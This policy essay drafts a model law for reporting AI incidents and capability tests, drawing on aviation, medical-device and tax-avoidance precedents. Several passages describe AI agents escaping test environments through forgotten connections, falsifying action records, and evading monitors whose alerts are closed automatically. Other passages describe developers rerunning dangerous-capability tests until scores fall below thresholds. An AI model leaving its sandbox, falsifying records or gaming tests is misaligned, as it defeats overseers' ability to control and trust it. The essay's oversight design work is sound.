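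In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards giving death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment missed some of what doctors knew about their patients, so a surgeon could improve a published rate by avoiding the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, studied elderly heart patients and found that surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients, sicker patients had worse outcomes, and the cost of care rose. It concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

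Publishing a rate is risky when a firm can change it by avoiding difficult cases. If a regulator ranked AI developers by incidents per thousand agent runs, a developer could improve its rank by adding thousands of trivial runs or dropping the tests most likely to provoke bad behaviour. Published accounts of each serious incident are harder to manipulate, because extra runs do not remove an incident from the record. Developers would still have an incentive to avoid risky tests, so those tests have to be compulsory.

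### Two confidential systems

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details. The FAA generally may not use the reports to punish people, unless a report concerns an accident or a crime, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent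 in about two million reports.

People often cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a reason to keep AI incident reports confidential, but it keeps only the reporter's identity secret. NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and alerts the industry to hazards, so a pilot at another airline can read what went wrong and avoid it. The state AI laws promise the public only aggregated information, which might show that four incidents of deception occurred but not how they happened. Aviation also relies on individuals who could safely say nothing, so it has to offer them secrecy to get their reports. AI developers have a legal duty to report, so offering them secrecy does less to bring in reports.

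From the late 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration let some makers of medical devices report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of one at a time, though deaths still needed individual reports. It wanted to spare its staff from reading thousands of similar accounts, but the summaries did not appear in the public database that doctors and researchers used. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the programme. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions in 2016, while the makers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in summaries.

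A surgeon who searched the database would have found fewer than 1% of that year's reports and might have concluded that staplers rarely fail. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million reports. It had held the information all along, so the failure was that others could not use it. A partial public record can mislead readers more than no record, because they have no reason to suspect that most of the reports are missing.

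### Dividing access by the risk of each fact

Some information about AI incidents is dangerous to publish. An account of how agents broke into a server could help others repeat the attack before the owner fixes the weakness, and a biological test published in full could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. Publishing these could reduce the company's profits, and it might also do wider harm if it helped less careful developers catch up.

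These reasons apply to particular facts, not to whole reports. The date of an incident, the number of agents involved and the type of system they entered would give an attacker or competitor very little. A rule could therefore divide one report among several groups of readers. For the attack on Hugging Face, the division might look like this:

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | The companies involved, the dates, the number of agents, the type of access, and whether anyone lost data | Within weeks |
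| **Other developers** | The weakness in the test environment that let the agents out | As soon as it would help them check their own systems |
| **Approved researchers and auditors** | The agents' records, without passwords, personal data or unrepaired flaws | After the first investigation |
| **The agency** | Everything, including the methods of attack and the reasons for each redaction | Immediately |

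The row for other developers matters because they may have the same weakness, as TWA's pilots did. Approved researchers check the agency's work, because the agency might overlook a pattern or prefer not to admit that it missed one. Even a small organisation can run such a system, as METR does. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

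Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a state agency that stores methods of attack attracts hackers. The agency can reduce these risks by leaving the most dangerous records on the developer's premises and reading them there, as long as the developer must preserve them and cannot refuse entry. Researchers could read the records under the same conditions.

The agency should have the final say on what belongs in each group, because a developer with that power can describe an embarrassing fact as a security risk. The developer should have to name the specific harm that publication would cause. Most such harms fade as owners repair their servers or competitors discover the technique for themselves, so each restriction should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the developer can show that the danger remains. An account of a software flaw would then become public once it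 could no longer help an attacker. Recipes for weapons would stay secret indefinitely.

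## Drafting a rule and searching it for loopholes

A legislature has to put triggers, registers and access rights into words, and a developer's lawyers will look for gaps in the wording. The drafter must first choose between precise rules and open standards. A precise rule, such as "report any crash in which an airbag inflates", specifies in advance what must be reported. Under a standard, such as "report any serious crash", an official or a court decides afterwards which crashes were serious.

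According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), precise rules usually cost more to write than standards, but standards cost more to use, because firms have to work out what they mean and officials have to judge each past event afresh. Firms are also more likely to do what the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A precise definition is therefore worth writing if the same kind of event keeps happening. If a definition of unauthorised access cost $2 million to write and cut the legal cost of classifying each event from $50,000 to $5,000, it would pay for itself after 45 events. California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

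A firm that wants to reveal little can exploit both broad standards and precise rules. If it must report events that "materially increased catastrophic risk", it can decide that an event did not, and nobody can easily prove it wrong. It can avoid a precise rule by arranging its affairs to fall just outside the wording.

### Obeying the letter

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) uses the term *creative compliance* for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. British employers once avoided a payroll tax by paying bonuses in shares. When Parliament extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, employers began paying bonuses in fine wine instead.

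A more elaborate example comes from company accounts. British companies had to include the debts of their subsidiaries. The law defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could therefore split the shares and board appointments equally with its bank, but give its own directors two votes each. It then controlled every decision while keeping the debts out of its accounts. Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one based on actual control. Companies then formed equal joint ventures and argued that neither partner was in control.

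Governments have responded with *anti-avoidance clauses*, which let an authority judge an arrangement by its substance rather than its form. McBarnet found that British accounting regulators seldom used theirs. Company law required directors to depart from specific rules if following them would not give "a true and fair view". The enforcement panel, set up in 1991, announced that it would use this principle against creative compliance, but ten years later it had not done so. A separate standard, which required companies to report the substance of their transactions, took nine years and four drafts to write. The panel had enforced it once, against a small company.

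The regulators had reason to hesitate, because they might lose in court and even a win could show advisers how to design the next scheme. When judges rejected one tax scheme, they remarked that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Advisers then gave later schemes a business purpose, recorded it in the minutes, and spread the transactions over a longer period. McBarnet thought an untested power might still deter some firms because they could not tell how far it reached, but that the effect would fade if the regulator never used it. Nobody can count the schemes that advisers dropped, so this record is weaker evidence of how much such powers prevent than of how they fail.

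American securities law requires an investor who acquires more than 5% of a public company's shares to disclose the stake. An anti-evasion clause treats people as owners if they use a contract to avoid ownership as part of "a plan or scheme to evade" that duty. In 2008 a federal judge applied the clause to TCI, a hedge fund that had bought contracts tracking the share price of the railway company CSX. But TCI had already built its position in secret, and the judge held that he could not cancel its votes. In 2011 the appeals judges could not agree on whether such contracts counted as ownership.

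Another objection is that these clauses may breach the rule of law, which in one classic formulation means the predominance of regular law over arbitrary power. Prebble and Prebble examine whether they do in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*. A firm that follows every published rule and still pays a penalty has a fair complaint. A reporting rule can largely avoid this problem by letting the agency order a report and penalising the developer only if it disobeys. A tax authority can't do the same, because the taxpayer's loss is the tax itself.

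*Constructing Compliance*, a paper on tax law, recommends combining general principles with detailed rules throughout a code, instead of relying mainly on one anti-avoidance clause. A model reporting rule can likewise combine a stated purpose, precise clauses and a limited power to deal with arrangements that escape those clauses.

### A first draft

A short rule for large frontier developers might begin like this:

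1. **Trigger.** Report any event in which a frontier model gains access to a system, network or channel without authorisation, whether or not it causes harm.
2. **Registered tests.** Before the first scored run of a test for a dangerous capability, register its tasks, set-up, number of runs and pass mark.
3. **Counts.** Every quarter, state the number of agent runs, alerts, investigations and incidents, even if there were no incidents.
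4. **Report fields.** Complete every field on the agency's form.
5. **Timing.** Report an event within 72 hours of when any employee knew, or should have known, about it.
6. **Checking.** Let inspectors appointed by the agency examine all relevant records.
7. **Access.** Publish each report within 30 days, leaving out anything that would be dangerous to publish.
8. **Revision.** The agency reviews the definitions every year.

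This draft is already much stricter than SB 53, but a developer could obey all eight clauses and reveal almost nothing.

A developer can avoid the reporting trigger by training a smaller model to imitate its frontier model and paying an outside company to run the riskiest experiments on it. The small model is below the computing threshold and the outside company is not a developer, so nobody has to report it if the model escapes. The trigger clause should cover every model derived from a frontier model, whoever runs it on the developer's behalf.

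A developer that has to register its tests can run the tasks first, save the answers without scoring them, read a few, and register the test only if the answers look reassuring. The rule should therefore require registration before the model attempts any of the tasks, except for declared practice tasks. A developer can also treat each week's version of a model as a new model that deserves a fresh test, so the report should show the results for all versions from the same training process together.

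A developer can lower its incident count by describing three months of escapes as one continuing incident in which "agents intermittently reached external resources". The clause needs to limit what a single incident can include.

A developer can truthfully fill in a report field with "under investigation" on the third day, but the draft lets it leave that answer there forever. If the developer doesn't yet know an answer, it should have to give a date by which it will supply one.

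If the reporting deadline starts when an employee learns of an event, a developer can avoid triggering it by having a program read alerts and close them automatically. Lawyers can then argue for years about whether an employee should have known. The deadline should start with the alert, whether a person or a program receives it.

Companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a data breach and then claim the findings are legally privileged. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report, largely because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. A statute can avoid this dispute by requiring a factual record that inspectors may read regardless of who commissioned it.

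A developer can withhold an entire report if every paragraph mixes harmless facts with dangerous ones. The rule should put the basic facts in fields that the developer can never withhold, and the dangerous details in a separate annex.

The agency should be able to add a new definition first and consult afterwards. If it has to consult first, developers who oppose the definition can delay it by prolonging the consultation, and the British accounting standard shows how long that can last.

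### The revised text

*Purpose: the agency should learn of every loss of control over a model, and every test for a dangerous capability, in time to prevent harm. Where a word is unclear, the meaning that serves this purpose applies.*

1. **Trigger.** A developer must report any event in which a covered model gains access to a system, network or channel without authorisation or falsifies a record of its actions, or in which anyone copies or alters the model's weights without permission. Harm is not required. A covered model is any frontier model that the developer trained, and any model derived from one, whoever runs it on the developer's behalf. Only the owner can authorise access to an outside system. Written limits that the developer set before the run determine access to its own systems; without them, any internet access is unauthorised.
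2. **Registered tests.** The developer must run the tests on the agency's list. It must register these, and any other test it may cite as evidence of safety, before any version of the model attempts the tasks, apart from declared practice tasks. It must report every run, show all versions from the same training process together, and explain what changed between them. The agency may order more runs.
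3. **Counts.** The developer must monitor every run in which it has weakened a model's safeguards. It must file a signed quarterly return of agent runs, the share monitored, alerts, investigations and incidents, even if there were no incidents. Access to each outside owner's systems counts separately, and an incident that lasts more than seven days counts again each week.
4. **Report fields.** Each answer must be a figure, a date or a short statement of fact. An answer of "unknown" must name the records checked and give a date, within 30 days, for a full answer.
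5. **Timing.** The developer must report access to outside systems, theft or alteration of weights, and falsified records within 72 hours of the first alert or complaint, whether a person or a program received it. Other events go in a monthly list. Anyone or anything that dismisses an alert must record the reason.
6. **Checking.** Inspectors appointed by the agency may examine logs and factual findings, including those gathered for lawyers. The developer must keep these for three years in searchable form. If an arrangement keeps an event or test outside clauses 1 to 3, the agency may order a report of it. Only disobeying the order carries a penalty. The agency must publish the number of orders each year.
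7. **Access.** Within 30 days of each report, the developer must publish the companies involved, the dates, the number of agents and the type of access, or, for a test, its name and whether the model passed. Dangerous details go in an annex for the agency, with the specific harm that publication would cause. The agency decides what stays secret, and each restriction expires after a year unless the agency renews it.
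8. **Revision.** The agency must review all definitions every year. It may add a trigger or field immediately for up to a year, and keep it after public consultation. Only the legislature may remove a trigger.

The new text is several times as long as the draft, and each addition gives lawyers another phrase to exploit. "Derived from", for example, will cause arguments about models that learned from another model's published answers. The power to order a report exists for such cases. It will not help if a developer lies and destroys the evidence, or if a danger is so new that nobody has thought to test for it. McBarnet concluded that legal changes alone are unlikely to end creative compliance unless firms also come to respect a law's purpose, which is hard for a drafter to bring about.

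### Two invented cases

**An agent leaves its test environment and harms nobody.** The agent is taking a coding test and is not allowed to use the internet. It finds a forgotten connection, reads two public web pages and returns to the test. A monitoring program flags this, and another program closes the alert a minute later.

SB 53 requires no report, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the developer. The first draft covers the event, but its deadline might never start because no employee knew about it. Under the revised text, reading a public page is not an intrusion on someone else's system, because the owner lets anyone read it. But the agent broke the developer's own written limits, so the event goes in the monthly list. The closing program cannot dismiss it as harmless, because the trigger does not depend on harm.

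The agency receives one line giving the date, the model and how the agent got out. Even that lets the agency warn other developers if three of them list the same weakness. If the agent had used a stolen password to read a private page, the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours. The rule would have failed if the monitoring program had missed the connection and no inspector had found it in the logs.

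**A developer repeats a test until the model scores below the threshold for extra safeguards.** The test has 40 tasks, and a model that solves 20 or more needs the safeguards. This model has a 55% chance of solving each task, so it solves 22 on average. A single run will still score below 20 about 21% of the time by chance, so a developer that keeps testing will probably soon get such a score.

Suppose a firm tests a new version of its model each week, and the versions score 23, 21, 24, 20 and then 18. Under SB 53, the firm might summarise only the last result and argue that the earlier ones concerned different models. Under the revised text, the report shows all five scores and their average, 21.2.

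The developer replies that it added safety training before the fifth test, which might have lowered the score. One result cannot show whether it did, because chance alone typically moves a score by about three tasks. The agency can order five more runs of the final version. If the training made no difference, the average of those runs would fall below 20 only about 7% of the time.

### Published proposals

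California is already considering changes to SB 53. Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September, nine months after the law took effect. The order followed new legislation to certify independent organisations that review AI models and to regulate AI auditors, which could reduce the shortage of qualified inspectors. The order's recommendations appeared on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

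A bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as SB 53 with evaluators working inside companies, stronger enforcement and a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present one. California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. These proposals would give the state the power to act on what a report reveals, which the model rule does not. The model rule is more specific about what the state would learn. A legislature could combine the proposals with the model rule, since officials need to know when to use a shutdown power.

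The proposals respond to a weakness that the advocacy group ARI identified a year earlier. According to its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote is more favourable to SB 53. It describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims. It also lists decisions California still has to make, such as how to sort incident reports by importance. The model rule would make sorting more urgent because it brings in more reports, although the monthly list separates minor events from serious ones.

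AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good reason not to fix in statute how developers must make models safe, but a weaker reason to avoid precise reporting duties, because the date of an escape or the number of test runs will mean the same thing whatever the next model can do.

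For models that developers use internally, Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. They give priority to four questions:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safeguards it uses;
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

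The model rule covers events and tests but not everyday use, so these questions would fill a gap in its quarterly return. However, only the last requires a number, and a developer could answer the others in general terms. "Significant change" is also open to interpretation, so a developer could give its models slightly more independence each week and never report one. Each report should therefore compare current use with that in the previous report rather than with the week before.

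Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but they think developers have weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them. That seems too optimistic for facts that only the developer can check.

### Where the comparison with drugs and securities breaks down

A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, whereas an AI developer may change a model, its tools or its safeguards every week, so its registered results go out of date. Reporting related versions together helps, but the agency also has to decide when a change is large enough to require a new test. Retesting after every small update would be impractical, and testing only at release would miss months of internal use.

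Medicine has measures that most doctors accept, such as blood pressure or survival, and companies have audited profits. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a weapon. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast with medicine in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and note that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Registering a test plan can show that a developer followed it, but not that the test measured the right thing.

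Some lessons from other industries are hard to apply to AI because there are so few developers. Hope, Hu and Lu used 14,865 annual reports to detect a small effect of specific wording. Five developers filing quarterly reports would take more than 700 years to produce that many. An AI agency will have little statistical evidence about which clauses work, but it can read every report closely, which the SEC cannot do with thousands of companies.

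Some findings are also too dangerous to publish, so outsiders cannot check AI developers the way researchers check drug trials. Securities law offers a limited precedent. A company can ask to delay disclosing a material cyberattack on security grounds, but it may delay only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

### What reporting would cost

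No one has published an estimate for a rule like this, but other regimes give a rough idea. The US government estimated that registering a clinical trial takes about 8 hours and posting its results about 40. The SEC estimates that a company's quarterly report takes under 200 hours. For a developer that registers 100 tests a year, the annual cost might be:

| Task | Basis | Cost at $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|
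| **Registering and reporting 100 tests** | 48 hours each | $1.2 million |
| **Four quarterly returns** | 200 hours each | $0.2 million |
| **Helping inspectors** | Two full-time staff | $1 million |
| **20 urgent incident reports** | $20,000 each | $0.4 million |
| **Total** | | **$2.8 million** |

This cost is about 0.6% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.014% for one with $20 billion. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the companies SB 53 covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their most advanced models. Compliance would cost more in the first year. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their own proposal, but they expected most of it to come from setting up the system, including making an inventory of the models used internally.

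The table leaves out the computing power and expert time needed to run the required tests and monitor agents, which could easily cost more than the paperwork. It also leaves out release delays. Smaller developers would find these burdens harder to bear, so they might report only incidents, as they do under SB 53.

The agency also needs staff. If five developers each register 100 tests and an official spends a day on each test, the work would occupy a little over two people full-time. The state can afford to employ them, but they would need enough technical skill to recognise a weak test.

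### Who should revise the definitions

A legislature is too slow to keep a list of tests for dangerous capabilities up to date, and developers have an interest in keeping the list short. The agency should therefore revise the tests and report fields every year, with advice from an independent technical panel. Between reviews, it could add a trigger within days if an incident revealed a gap. The legislature could review the whole law every three years, including which developers it covers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be ready to change what their thresholds measure, as well as the numbers. Computing power, for instance, may become a poor measure if small models can learn dangerous skills from large ones.

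Independent panel members will be hard to find. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency office. Such moves are natural in a small field and do not show bias. But panel members should declare their interests and wait a fixed period before joining a developer whose reporting duties they advised on.

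Frequent revision makes it harder to compare one year's figures with the next. When a definition changes, developers should report under both versions for one quarter so that the agency can tell whether incidents increased or the definition merely widened.

CSIS notes that American states and other countries disagree on key definitions, and that such details have often obstructed legislation. California, New York and Illinois could reduce the burden on developers by jointly maintaining one list of definitions. But lobbyists could then narrow all three laws by getting that list changed, so each reporting trigger should stay in force in a state until that state's legislature votes to remove it.
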